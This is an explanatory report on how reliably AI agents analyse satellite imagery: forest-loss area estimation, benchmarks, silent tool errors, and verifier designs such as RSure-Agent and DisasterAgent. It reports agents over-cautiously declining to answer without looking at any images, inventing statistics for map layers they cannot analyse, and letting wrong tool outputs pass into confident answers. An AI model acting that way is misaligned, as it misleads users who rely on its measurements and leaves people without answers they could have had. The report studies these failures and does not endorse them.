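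### Who labels the reference sample?

An agent could draw the random sample, fill in the error matrix and calculate the margin of error in seconds, but labeling the sampled pixels is the hard part. If three analysts each inspect 640 pixels, they make 1,920 inspections, and halving the margin would take about four times as many pixels. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend setting aside at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for checking accuracy.

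Every pixel in the region must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling, which rules out checking only the places that are easy to reach. The labels must cover the same period as the map, be independent of the map's training data, and be clearly more accurate than the map.

A report with a proper margin of error therefore depends on human labelling, even if nobody reviews the report before release. The labels also go out of date, so those for 2000 to 2010 can't be used to estimate how much forest loss a map missed in 2026.

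A model might help by doing the labelling instead of a person, but it would need to be very accurate because loss is so rare. If a person or model wrongly labelled 1% of the pixels without loss as loss, the estimate in the example would rise by about 8,800 hectares. That is more than the whole margin of error, which does not include labelling errors because the formula assumes that the labels are correct.

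In EarthRecord, the six leading agents answered 92.0% of questions correctly in all three attempts when they could compute the answer from variables in the data, but only 61.1% when they had to map the change from images. Labelling a single pixel is easier than mapping a whole site, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well the agents would label a sample. Zhang and colleagues used AI only to draft the reference answers to 37 questions about things such as the causes of a change, and people reviewed every draft.

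### Reusing old accuracy figures

An agent can avoid new labels by reusing a correction from an earlier check. In the example, the estimate was 1.175 times the pixel count, so the agent could multiply every later pixel count from the same mapping system by 1.175.

Reusing the old correction assumes that the balance between false and missed loss stays the same, but that balance can change even if the system performs as before. The map finds about 75% of the true loss and wrongly labels about 0.25% of the other land as loss. If the true loss fell by 90%, to 2,116 hectares, the map would find 1,584 of them and add about 2,207 hectares of false loss, giving a pixel count of 3,791 hectares. The old correction would raise this to 4,456 hectares, more than twice the true figure, and make a successful conservation policy look less effective than it was.

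The accuracy of a global map also varies from place to place, so an accuracy figure for all tropical forests may be far off for one district in Borneo. Global Forest Watch's *How accurate is accurate enough?* discusses a widely used global map of tree cover change. Its makers first checked it against 1,500 sample blocks, each 120 metres on a side, and published results for the world and for four broad climate zones.

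Global Forest Watch, an online platform that distributes the map, advises caution with local figures such as hectares of tree cover loss. It recommends getting more information about local accuracy, for instance from satellite images or people who know the area, and avoiding strong claims where accuracy is low. An agent that downloads the map and counts the pixels in one district without looking for local evidence goes against this advice.

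Global Forest Watch explains that tree cover loss includes natural disturbances and timber harvesting in plantations, which most people would not call deforestation. An agent that copied the number correctly but called it "deforestation" would make a false statement.

Reusing the sample locations is safer than reusing the accuracy figures. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a scheme in which change-detection software flags the old sample points that have probably changed. Analysts revisit those points and a random selection of the rest, and recheck the full set after a longer period, such as five years. This saves a lot of work, but people still provide the new labels.

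Mapmakers can also build the correction into the map by choosing the threshold for "loss" so that the pixel count for the whole region equals the estimate from the reference sample. They can add versions that match the low and high ends of the interval, and an agent could then count pixels in all three and report a range. The errors balance only for the region as a whole, so the counts for a single district could still be wrong.

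### Prediction-powered inference

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference gets more out of a small number of labels by combining them with a model's predictions for everywhere else. For an area, the estimate is

average prediction over all the land + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled land

If the prediction is 1 where the map shows loss and 0 elsewhere, the first part is the share of the region's pixels that the map marks as loss. The second part corrects the bias in that share. Because the correction comes from real labels, the method remains valid even when the model is poor, although the interval gets wider.

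*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on forest loss in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. The researchers had 1,596 reliable labels for parcels of land, most of them from field visits. In each of 100 trials, they kept a random selection of the labels and hid the rest. The predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of lost forest. The labels alone gave an interval that contained the true share but was wider than the prediction-powered one. The prediction-powered method needed 21 labels to show that any forest had been lost, while the traditional method needed 35.

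Showing that some forest disappeared is much easier than measuring how much. In Olofsson and colleagues' example, 640 randomly chosen labels alone would give a margin of error of about 10,600 hectares. Prediction-powered inference with the same labels would reduce it to about 6,350 hectares, which would take about 1,770 pixels to match with labels alone. That is a large gain, but the stratified method already gives a slightly smaller margin of 6,158 hectares.

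For a simple average, the prediction-powered formula matches what survey statisticians call a difference estimator, which Tyukavina and colleagues list among the established tools for area estimation. In simulations of maize area, *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) found that prediction-powered intervals overlapped with those from post-stratification, which sorts a random sample by map class after it is drawn. Both methods also narrowed the interval for forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon, using 1,386 labelled points.

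Later versions improve on the original without removing the need for labels:

- *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the predictions get, which protects against a bad model. On the Amazon data, where the predictions were already very accurate, it performed about the same as the original.
- *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains the model on the labelled data itself, in rotating portions, and gave narrower and more stable intervals for Amazon deforestation. It reduces the number of field visits but still needs some.
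- *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) produced intervals 9.0% narrower than PPI++ with 800 labels. Since intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, that is worth roughly 170 extra labels.

In its basic form, the method assumes that the labelled land is a random sample of the land being studied. The Amazon test met this condition because the researchers split one dataset at random. If an agent used labels from last decade or a neighbouring country, the condition would not be met, but the formula would produce an equally narrow interval with no sign of the problem.

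### Conformal prediction and model confidence

Conformal prediction also starts from labelled examples that the model did not train on. It measures how often and how badly the model gets them wrong, then gives each new pixel a set of possible labels large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works with any model, but it assumes that new pixels come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it has the same difficulty with new years and places.

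A 95% guarantee for pixels also doesn't give a margin of error for the total area lost. The prediction sets can be wrong for 5% of the region, which in the example is 45,000 hectares, more than twice the estimated loss. A method could leave "loss" out of every set and still meet the target, because almost 98% of the region had no loss. Some versions guarantee 95% for each class separately, but these need enough labelled examples of loss and still don't give a margin for the total.

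*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* states that uncertainty for a map differs from uncertainty for single predictions, because users add pixels into regional totals and compare them between years. As in the temperature maps, errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated, which makes the uncertainty of those totals harder to calculate.

Tyukavina and colleagues reject the spread between repeated runs of a mapping model as a measure of uncertainty for pixel counts, because it shows only how well the model reproduces its training data. If every run misses the same small clearings, the runs will produce similar areas that are all wrong. An agent could still report this spread, or the model's own confidence, to avoid using labels.

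### Whether AI agents report their uncertainty

*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of risks in AI-driven mapping, argues that systems used for important decisions should be required to carry uncertainty through each step and show users a confidence label. EarthRecord, which offers some evidence on how agents behave now, required each agent to submit a confidence score and a summary of its method with caveats, and allowed it to answer "insufficient evidence".

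Most agents declined to answer when they had too little data. Twelve of the 238 questions covered periods with too few clear images for any conclusion, and ten of the twelve agents declined to answer these in at least 30 of 36 attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash declined in only five. Three of OpenAI's models were too cautious on the 41 questions that required a map of what had happened on the ground. They declined in 46% to 67% of attempts, mostly without looking at any images, but were right 85% to 98% of the time when they did answer.

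Declining to estimate an area is a crude way to express uncertainty about it. With 640 labels, an agent should report an estimate with a wide interval, which is more useful than a bare number or a refusal. EarthRecord doesn't measure how often agents gave such an interval, because it scores only the conclusion.

Its scoring could even mark a better answer wrong. The reference answers for forest loss come from a global map that the agents can't see, and a numerical answer counts as right if it is within a set tolerance of the reference value, which is always at least 5% either way. If the reference value were the 18,000-hectare pixel count in Olofsson and colleagues' example and the tolerance were 5%, an agent that reported the pixel count would pass, and one that reported the sample-based estimate of 21,158 hectares would fail.

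## Wrong tool outputs in 1,229 runs of remote sensing agents

EarthRecord's results don't show whether a wrong conclusion came from a bad mask, a bad calculation or a misreading of good numbers. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the intermediate steps in 1,229 runs of agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. By its figures, a tool ran normally but returned a wrong output that led the agent to a wrong answer in about 370 runs, or 30%.

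### Three benchmarks and their agents

The runs come from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Liu and colleagues used the agent that each benchmark's makers had published with it.

*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces EarthBench, a set of 248 questions on subjects such as temperature, water, vegetation and disasters. Twelve specialists helped build it by writing a program to solve each question and recording the output of every step. A question takes 5.4 steps on average, and the accompanying agent can choose among 104 tools.

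ThinkGeo has 436 tasks that test planning and spatial reasoning on images. *TerraLogic* (Yan, Mou and colleagues, 2026) has 545 tasks on optical, radar and infrared images, with themes such as urban heat and the break-up of forests. An agent typically has to outline objects in an image, apply a spatial rule such as a maximum distance, and count or measure what is left.

The recorded steps and known answers in a benchmark make it possible to tell a wrong tool output from a right one, but an agent working outside a benchmark has neither.

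### How often a wrong output became a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues calculated three rates:

- **Dependence** is the share of all runs in which the agent used at least one tool output in its later reasoning. Only outputs about the ground count, such as a mask, a count or a temperature.
- **Silent error** is the share of those dependent runs in which at least one output was wrong although the tool reported no fault.
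- **Propagation** is the share of runs with a silent error in which the agent relied on the wrong output and gave a wrong final answer that matched it.

The last column multiplies the three rates to give the share of all runs lost in this way.

| Benchmark | Agent | Language model | Dependence | Silent error | Propagation | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | Earth-Agent | GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% | about 17% |
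| ThinkGeo | ThinkGeo-Agent | GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% | about 35% |
| TerraLogic | HieraPlan | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% | about 33% |

For TerraLogic, for example, 0.881 × 0.398 × 0.932 = 0.327. The percentages correspond to 41 runs on EarthBench, 151 on ThinkGeo and 178 on TerraLogic. The wrong output reached the answer in these 370 runs, about nine in ten of the 406 that had a silent error.

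The agents also failed for many other reasons. Their published accuracies are 65.6% on EarthBench, 9.8% on ThinkGeo and 25.7% on TerraLogic. If the examined runs were about as accurate, silent errors accounted for roughly 48%, 38% and 44% of the wrong answers, respectively.

The tasks and tools also differ from row to row, so the table does not show that GPT-5 handles wrong outputs better than GPT-4o. The answer format may also matter, because EarthBench questions can come with a list of options, and an agent whose measurement is slightly off may still pick the right one. Feng and colleagues found that leading models got about 37% of the questions right without any tools, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct measurement.

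### A swimming pool counted as vehicles

In one task, the agent had to measure the area covered by small vehicles in an image. The segmentation tool, which outlines objects, ran without an error and returned a mask. The measuring tool then calculated an area of 506.6 square metres from that mask.

The mask covered a swimming pool. After a second segmentation model, SAM 2.1, refined the mask, its area came to 34.2 square metres, within the benchmark's accepted range of 29.4 to 35.9. At about 8 square metres per car, the area before refinement would correspond to about 60 cars and the refined area to about four.

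An agent that retries only when a tool returns an error would have kept the first figure, because neither tool returned one. The measuring tool calculated the area correctly, but from the wrong pixels. A reader of the finished report would also have had little chance of noticing the mistake, since 507 square metres of vehicles is normal for a car park.

### How RSure-Agent checks a tool output

The correction came from RSure-Agent, which Liu and colleagues built to catch such errors. It checks every tool output about the ground before the language model can reason with it.

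The check starts with the tool, which must return evidence along with its output. The evidence covers the source (the detection model, its thresholds, the sensor and the resolution), the intermediate results (object outlines, confidence scores and pixel counts) and whether the data are valid, for example through a mask of the usable pixels. If the data are too poor, the tool must return "insufficient" and a reason instead of an estimate. The language model that wrote the temperature report for Ras Al Khaimah received no such evidence.

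An ordinary program then applies fixed rules. It blocks an output if the tool reported a problem, required evidence is missing, coordinates or statistics are invalid, or a mask is empty when the calculation needs an area. It also blocks repeated calls. These rules take little compute and are consistent, but they can't detect a pool among the vehicles, and the pool mask passed all of them.

Next, the system looks up how well the same tool has done on similar tasks. To build this record, Liu and colleagues ran an agent with GPT-4o once on each of 1,200 other tasks, which produced 10,795 tool calls. For each combination of task type and tool setting, the reliability score is

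score = (successful calls + 1) / (all calls + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a short record from scoring exactly 0 or 1. For example, one success in one call gives 0.67, and 8 successes in 26 calls give 0.321. The system ignores any combination with fewer than eight calls.

Scores vary widely. Counting objects scores 0.975 on counting tasks with one common setting. An agent would use a change-detection tool to report forest loss or flood damage, but the dedicated change-detection mode scores only 0.321 on change-detection tasks. Detecting objects in the images scores 0.830 on the same tasks.

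However, the score is a rough guide, because it does not measure whether each call was right. A call counts as successful if it ran normally, had a valid format and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. A perfect mask therefore counts as a failure if the task failed for another reason, and a bad mask can count as a success if the agent guessed the right answer. The change-detection mode may also score low partly because the agent used it on the hardest tasks.

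Finally, a verifier judges the output. The verifier is a language model that receives the image, the question, the tool call, the output, the evidence and the reliability score. A low score calls for stricter checking, but a high score does not excuse missing evidence. The verifier can do one of three things:

- **Accept.** The output and its evidence go into the record that the agent reasons from.
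- **Request more evidence.** The agent gets an explanation of what is missing and can make up to three follow-up calls.
- **Reject.** The agent gets the reason, but not the output, and has to plan again.

In the vehicle task, the verifier did not accept the pool mask and triggered the refinement. None of its three verdicts sends an output to a person. At the end of a run, the language model writes its answer in a new session that contains only the task, the accepted outputs and any background notes the model looked up.

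This design could catch some of the reservoir errors described earlier. A verifier that compared the water mask with the image might detect the shadow on the bank. In the hidden-water case, it would probably accept both masks, because each mask is correct and the verifier checks each output without access to the earlier ones. The wrong month enters the text after the last tool call, so the verifier would never check it.

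### What the checks changed

Liu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on the three benchmarks, both with and without the checks. They also tested the verifier without the reliability score.

| Benchmark | Propagation without checks | Propagation with checks | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with verifier only | Accuracy with verifier and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5% | 69.6% | 64.9% | 66.9% | 68.1% |
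| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% | 26.4% | 29.7% | 31.4% |

Adding checks to the agent reduced propagation, meaning how often wrong tool outputs carried into its answers, by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points. Without the checks, the agent propagated wrong outputs even more often than the benchmarks' own agents did, so the reduction relative to those agents is smaller, at 12.4 points on EarthBench, 20.3 on ThinkGeo and 17.7 on TerraLogic, although those agents used different tools and, on two of the benchmarks, a different language model.

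Propagation was still high with the checks on. In 70% to 76% of the runs that contained a wrong output, the agent gave a wrong answer that matched one. The verifier must have accepted that output, because the final answer draws only on accepted outputs. The study does not report how many runs contained a wrong output with the checks on, so the share of all runs lost in this way can't be recalculated.

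Accuracy rose much less than propagation fell. On EarthBench, the agent answered about 169 of the 248 questions correctly instead of 161, and three of those eight extra answers came with the reliability score. Blocking a wrong mask is not enough to get a correct answer, because the agent still has to find a better tool or setting and then finish the task without another mistake.

At least one output failed verification in 569 of the 1,229 runs. The verifier requested more evidence in 545 of them, and the agent then obtained an acceptable output in 520. It answered only 246 of those 520 tasks correctly. The verifier rejected outputs outright only 52 times across all runs.

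On EarthBench, the checks increased the number of language model calls by 17.6%, the amount of text processed by 19.2% and the average time per question by 3.6%, from 460 to 477 seconds. For a report that someone will act on, even a modest gain justifies this small amount of extra computation and time.

Verifiers cannot fill some gaps in the data. One question asked for the average land temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the data contained only seven images, all from June to August. RSure-Agent noticed that September was missing and calculated an average of 314.02 K from the seven images, which the verifier correctly accepted as their average. The benchmark requires agents to choose one of the listed answers, so RSure-Agent chose the closest, 314.56 K. The right answer was 312.02 K. In a written report, the agent could have given the average for June to August and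 stated that September was missing, which would have been more useful than any of the options.

Another question concerned the yearly temperature trend in the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. Earth-Agent used only the image from 1 January of each year and found a rise of 0.58 K a year. RSure-Agent averaged all 161 images by year and found a fall of 1.45 K a year, which led it to the correct option. The trend tool worked correctly in both cases, and the results differed because the agents chose different images. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero (the p-values were 1.00 and 0.71), so a report that gave either figure without saying this would mislead readers.

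### When the verifier is the same model as the agent

In RSure-Agent, the verifier that checks tool outputs is the same language model as the agent (GPT-5, for example), running in a separate session.

The verifier runs in a separate session and does not see the agent's earlier reasoning, so a mistaken plan there can't bias its judgment. It also has the narrower job of considering whether the outlined object is a vehicle. An agent in the middle of a ten-step task may not look closely at the mask.

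But two copies of a model are likely to misread the same images. If GPT-5 tends to mistake building shadows for water, it may do so both as agent and as verifier. The overlap could be greater in RSure-Agent, because some of its perception tools work by prompting a model that reads images. If that is also the same model, it could produce a wrong output, approve it and write it into the answer, all because of a single weakness. Liu and colleagues also cite research on a bias towards agreement in models that judge agents' behaviour.

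Shared weaknesses may not be the cause of the high remaining propagation, because many wrong outputs would be hard for any checker to spot. A pool labelled as a vehicle is obvious once someone looks, but a mask that is 15% too large or a count of 47 ships when there are 52 can look normal. A direct test would keep GPT-5 as the agent and use a different company's model as the verifier. If propagation then fell much further, shared weaknesses would be the likely explanation. In their ablations, Liu and colleagues switched the verifier and the score on and off to see what each contributes, but they did not swap the verifier's model.

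One comparison suggests that evidence from inside the tool helps more than having the same model check the output again. In an adapted version of an older method, Tools Fail, the model judges each tool output using the image, the task and a checklist. This raised accuracy on EarthBench from 64.9% to 65.3%, or about one question. RSure-Agent's verifier, which also gets the evidence from inside the tool, reached 66.9% without the reliability score. The four-question gap is too small to be conclusive, but it makes sense that a checker does better with information the agent would not otherwise have.

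Simple rules about plausible values could also help, because they don't share the model's weaknesses. A rule that no small vehicle covers more than 20 square metres would have caught the pool without a language model, if the tool had returned each object's outline. Such rules only work where someone knows the plausible range in advance, and they would not catch a reservoir measurement that is off by a tenth.

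If the model that writes a report also checks the tool outputs, stating that the measurements "were verified" may lead readers to assume that a person or an independent system checked them. It would be more accurate to state that the same model checked the tool outputs and wrote the report.

### Errors that produce a message

Earlier studies of these agents mostly counted failures that are easier to see than a wrong tool output. Feng and colleagues sorted the errors of four models on EarthBench into five types: calling a tool that doesn't exist, opening a file that doesn't exist, passing invalid parameters, failing to stop when the task is done, and system faults. All five leave a trace in the log, such as an error message or a long series of repeated calls. None of them covers a wrong mask from a tool that ran normally.

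Counting only visible errors can be a misleading measure of reliability. GPT-5 made the most visible errors of the four models, mainly invalid parameters, but also had the highest accuracy. An agent that gets an error message can correct the call and try again. Feng and colleagues also describe failures without visible errors. On tasks with ordinary colour images, an agent sometimes chose the same tools as the experts but still got a wrong answer because the image-recognition models behind those tools were not good enough.

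Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, show how much error messages help. Their benchmark has 53 mapping tasks and 117 tools, and GPT-4o scores each finished map from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference map. When agents had to carry out a fixed plan without adjusting it, every model scored below 4. When they could read each result or error message before choosing the next step, the best model scored 78.1. (The text of the paper calls this model Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the tables call it Claude 3.5.)

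Even then, the best model's final tool settings matched the reference in only 54% of steps. Some mismatches may be harmless, and others would stop the tool with an error. The dangerous settings, such as a distance threshold of 500 metres where the task needs 50, let the tool run normally but give a wrong result. The agent gets no error message, so it has no reason to try again.

Yan and colleagues' analysis of TerraLogic comes closer to the problem of silent errors. They sorted failures into four types, and for GPT-4o, the model with the highest accuracy, the shares were:

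| Type of failure | Share of GPT-4o's errors |
|---|---|
| Badly formatted tool calls or answers | 41.65% |
| Perception, such as misreading a land-cover mask or a change map | 41.26% |
| Reasoning | 13.49% |
| Wrong choice or use of tools | 3.60% |

Better software could remove most of the formatting errors, for example by rejecting malformed calls and prompting the agent to retry. Perception errors are harder to detect because the agent's answer can look complete and well formed.

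Errors also build up over long tasks. GPT-4o correctly answered 35.4% of the TerraLogic tasks that combined recognising objects, applying spatial rules and calculating quantities, but only 9.8% of those that took at least four tool calls. A long report contains many such chains of tool calls, so a low error rate for single measurements does not mean most reports will be error-free.

### Map layers that an agent can display but not analyse

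A tool must at least run before it can return a wrong output. An agent can also write a number without calling any tool.

*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that invite this mistake. Its agent covers Spain and Portugal and can calculate statistics from three environmental datasets, including one on soil erosion. It can show seven more layers on a map but has no tool to analyse them. The researchers call these layers "natural hallucination traps". If a user asks for the average value of one of them in a province, the agent should say that it can't calculate this. A model might instead supply a plausible figure because the layer is visible on the map.

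The paper reports that missing tool calls caused 68.0% of the errors in 1,429 failed runs, while extracting the wrong data caused 9.7%. It gives no separate rate for invented statistics, and a missing call doesn't always lead to an invented number, because the agent may decline to answer or leave something out. Still, the result shows that agents often finish a task without making a measurement it requires.

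RSure-Agent's verifier checks tool outputs, so it would not check a number that the model invented. The model is less likely to invent numbers when it writes the final answer only from accepted outputs, but it still could. Catching an invented number requires checking the text itself, either by comparing its claims with the image evidence, as one system for disaster reports does, or by linking each claim to a computed step.

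The benchmark also rewards caution about small differences. In one task, the agent must decide whether Murcia or Córdoba is better suited to storing carbon dioxide underground. The tool returns 68.5% for Murcia and 68.4% for Córdoba. The expected answer includes both figures and the caveat that the difference is within tolerance. Even if an agent copied the numbers correctly, it would mislead the user by saying Murcia was better suited without this caveat.

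### Which models these results describe

Most of these figures come from models that are no longer the strongest available. The three rates come from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Of the nine models Diaz-Ireland and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 60.8%. Yan and colleagues got their best result, 25.7%, with GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues tested RSure-Agent with newer models too, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks:

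| Model in RSure-Agent | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.2% | 14.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 23.6% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.2% | 26.4% | 33.0% |

*GeoForge* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on EarthBench, 74.3% with GPT-5 and 77.1% with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The system it describes stores and reuses lessons from earlier runs. These scores may not be comparable with RSure-Agent's, because EarthBench has two versions, one of which includes hints about how to solve each question. RSure-Agent worked without hints, but several of the older results the paper uses for comparison match the version with hints.

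Before GeoForge stores a lesson from a past run for reuse, it checks that the run used tools, produced a complete answer and did not repeat itself too often. These checks do not cover whether the tool outputs were right, so a workflow that produced a silent error could enter the memory and affect later runs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and an agent built on one of them would probably score higher. It is harder to predict how many fewer silent errors it would make, because many of them start in the tools. A better language model that calls the same segmentation tool with the same settings will get the same pool mask. It could choose a better tool or inspect the mask more carefully, but the results with GPT-4o and GPT-5 give little evidence that a stronger model does so without added checks. Without its checks, RSure-Agent with GPT-5 carried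 wrong outputs into its answers in 93.4% of affected runs on ThinkGeo and 96.8% on TerraLogic, slightly more often than the benchmarks' own agents did with GPT-4o.

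## Disaster reports that cite their image evidence

RSure-Agent's verifier checks tool outputs, so a false sentence that the model writes afterwards can still reach the reader. *DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks the claims its report cites. The agent compares a satellite image from before a disaster with one from after, breaks its findings into single claims and scores each claim against the images. It then writes a damage report with numbered citations to the claims that passed. A reader who doubts a sentence can follow its number to outlined regions in the two images.

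The citations make a report easier to check, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the cited evidence supports the sentences.

### A graph of regions and changes

One language model, Qwen3.5-27B, directs every stage. It reads images as well as text and had no special training on disasters. It first plans a series of calls to specialised tools. One recognises the type of disaster, two grade the damage to buildings, and another finds roads under water or debris. A general segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines features such as water, farmland and forest. An ordinary program runs the calls and stores the results in a graph.

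Each node in the graph is one region in one image, such as a building or a lake. The node stores a label, a mask, a bounding box, the tool's confidence score and any damage grade. Links connect each region to its three nearest neighbours and record the direction, such as "upper right".

More links connect the regions before the disaster to those after it. To find which regions correspond, the program calculates how far their masks overlap, a measure known as intersection over union:

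overlap = area that both masks cover / area that at least one of them covers

For each earlier region, it takes the later region with the highest overlap and records the change by fixed rules:

| Overlap | Label | Later area / earlier area | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Any | Any | Disappeared |
| 0.3 or more | Different | Any | Transitioned to the new label |
| 0.3 or more | Same | Above 1.5 | Expanded |
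| 0.3 or more | Same | Below 0.667 | Shrunk |
| 0.3 or more | Same | 0.667 to 1.5 | Maintained |

A later region that doesn't overlap any earlier one by at least 0.3 counts as "appeared".

These rules misclassify the largest floods. If a lake grows and its new mask contains all of the old one, the overlap equals the old area divided by the new area. If the lake doubles in size, the overlap is 0.5, and the program correctly records that it expanded. If it quadruples, the overlap is only 0.25, and the program records that the lake disappeared and a different body of water appeared. The program can therefore record "expanded" only when such a lake grows to between 1.5 and about 3.3 times its old area. The language model also receives the images and may still describe the flood correctly, but the evidence it cites from the graph would be wrong.

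### Single claims and a cut-off of 0.7

The language model reads a summary of the graph and turns it into short claims. For each one, it lists the regions and links that support it. An example from the paper is "The river expanded and submerged adjacent farmland." (Even this short sentence makes two statements, which will share one score.)

Each claim then goes back to the same model in a separate call, with only the two original images. The model returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the program drops every claim that scores below 0.7. Li and colleagues argue that such models judge a given statement more reliably than they describe an image freely. Withholding the graph also makes sense, because a model that saw the tools' results might just repeat them. The model still has its own weaknesses in a separate call, as in RSure-Agent.

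The model writes the description from the numbered claims and their scores, copies of the images with the damage outlined in colour, and the descriptions of three similar past disasters. It is instructed to cite the claims that support what it writes. The program adds a reference list with the text, score and regions for each cited claim.

The model then writes recovery advice using the original images, its own description and the advice from the past cases, but not the claims or the outlines. An error in the description can therefore carry over into the new advice.

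The model scores the claims before it writes the report, and no step checks the finished sentences. A sentence can therefore cite a claim that passed the scoring but go well beyond that claim.

### Results on DisasterM3 and RSCC

In their main test, Li and colleagues ran their agent on 2,512 image pairs from *DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 26,988 satellite images of 36 disasters. Experts drafted a reference description for each scene, and GPT-4o polished the text. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each of the agent's descriptions with the reference and gave it three scores from 0 to 5. Precision measures whether the damage the agent mentions is right, recall measures how much of the damage in the reference it includes, and factual correctness measures how free the description is of invented content.

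The table compares DisasterAgent with its base model and with Earth-Agent, the agent from EarthBench, which had the same tools in this test.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Earth-Agent | DisasterAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster types identified | 70.25% | 95.18% | 95.47% |
| Average error in the count of damaged buildings | 30.05 | 18.82 | 19.00 |
| Precision | 2.16 | 2.72 | 3.20 |
| Recall | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.52 |
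| Factual correctness | 1.81 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| Recovery advice (average of three scores) | 2.86 | 3.15 | 3.22 |

The two agents are nearly equal in the first two rows, where the results depend mostly on the tools, and Earth-Agent's building counts were slightly better. DisasterAgent's graph, claims and citations improved the scores for its descriptions but not its measurements. Its count of damaged buildings in a scene would be off by 19 on average, even with a citation.

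When Li and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, the average of the three description scores rose from 1.88 for the model alone to 2.36 with the tools, 2.59 with the graph and 2.87 with all the evidence. Nearly half of the improvement came from the tools.

Next, they removed one kind of evidence at a time from the full system:

| Version | Average description score | Factual correctness |
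|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| Without the outlined images | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Without the claims | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Without the past cases | 2.56 | 2.60 |

The outlined images made almost no difference. Removing the claims led to a drop of 0.29 points, but their check was removed too, so the effect of the 0.7 cut-off is unclear from this test. The researchers could test the cut-off separately by keeping every claim regardless of its score.

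In the last row, the system had the claims and outlined images but no past cases, and it scored 2.56, no better than the 2.59 it got from the graph alone. By this measure, the claims improved the descriptions only when the model could also read descriptions of past disasters.

The second benchmark, from *RSCC* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 988 test pairs and measures how similar in meaning a description is to the reference. DisasterAgent scored 67.18%, against 51.84% for its base model. Earth-Agent with the same tools scored 65.88%, so DisasterAgent's own design accounts for at most 1.3 points of the 15.34-point gain.

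A language model, QvQ-Max, wrote the RSCC references with the help of human damage labels, and experts approved 92.3% of the 988 they checked. When Chen and colleagues gave a small model, InternVL3-8B, the disaster type and the true number of buildings at each damage level, its similarity score rose from 51.84% to 78.57%, well above DisasterAgent's. That suggests better damage measurements could still improve the agent's descriptions a lot, although the prompt also supplied some of the vocabulary used to write the references.

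### An explosion that the base model called a tsunami

In one DisasterM3 scene, an explosion had damaged buildings near a body of water. The base model alone called the explosion a tsunami and described "erosion and sediment redistribution" along the coast. The reference reports no change to the water, and the judge gave the description 0 out of 5 for factual correctness.

DisasterAgent identified the explosion, reported the destruction of a "large warehouse structure on the right side", and found the roads and water unchanged. Its report scored 5 out of 5. Having the correct disaster type kept the model from inventing coastal damage to fit a tsunami. This is a favourable example, however, because explosions are among the disaster types where DisasterAgent had its largest lead.

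DisasterAgent's report also disagrees with the reference about where the damage is, despite its perfect score for factual correctness. The reference places the damage in the centre and at the bottom of the images, while DisasterAgent places it on the right. Both could be partly true of a building in the lower right, but a rescue team would need to know which is correct. The judge took one point off for precision and one for recall.

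DisasterAgent cited a claim for the word "explosion", so that claim must have scored at least 0.7 in the claim check. The model that gave this score labeled the scene a tsunami when used alone. It may score statements more accurately than it describes images, as Li and colleagues argue, or it may tend to give high scores to any claim. Having it score "This was a tsunami" for the same images would help to distinguish these explanations, because a useful verifier would have to reject that claim.

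For some claims, the verifier is also weaker than the tool it checks. Qwen3.5-27B's building counts were off by an average of 30 without the tools and 19 with them. It has little basis for confirming that 45 buildings are damaged rather than 60, so it could reject a correct count or accept a wrong one.

### More facts or more familiar wording?

The judge in these tests reads the generated description and the reference but does not see the images, so a high score for factual correctness means that the two texts agree. If the experts left a real crack in a bridge out of the reference, a description that mentions it could lose points.

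The choice of judge may also affect the scores. TEOChat, an older model for satellite images, averaged 1.77 for its descriptions when Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, but 1.29 in the DisasterAgent tests. Other differences between the tests may have contributed. The gap of 0.48 is almost as large as DisasterAgent's lead of 0.51 over Earth-Agent, so it is safest to compare scores only within one set of tests.

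With the past cases, factual correctness rose from 2.60 to 2.88 and recall from 2.14 to 2.52. But the cases also make these scores harder to interpret, because they come from the training split of DisasterM3 and so share their authors and style with the test references.

A description of an earlier disaster normally contains no facts about the new one. It could still help the model interpret an image, for instance by explaining what burned forest looks like from above. But it also shows the model the references' usual content and phrasing. For the explosion scene, the reference lists no change to the roads, vegetation or water, and no visible farmland. A model given three similar texts can easily produce the same list.

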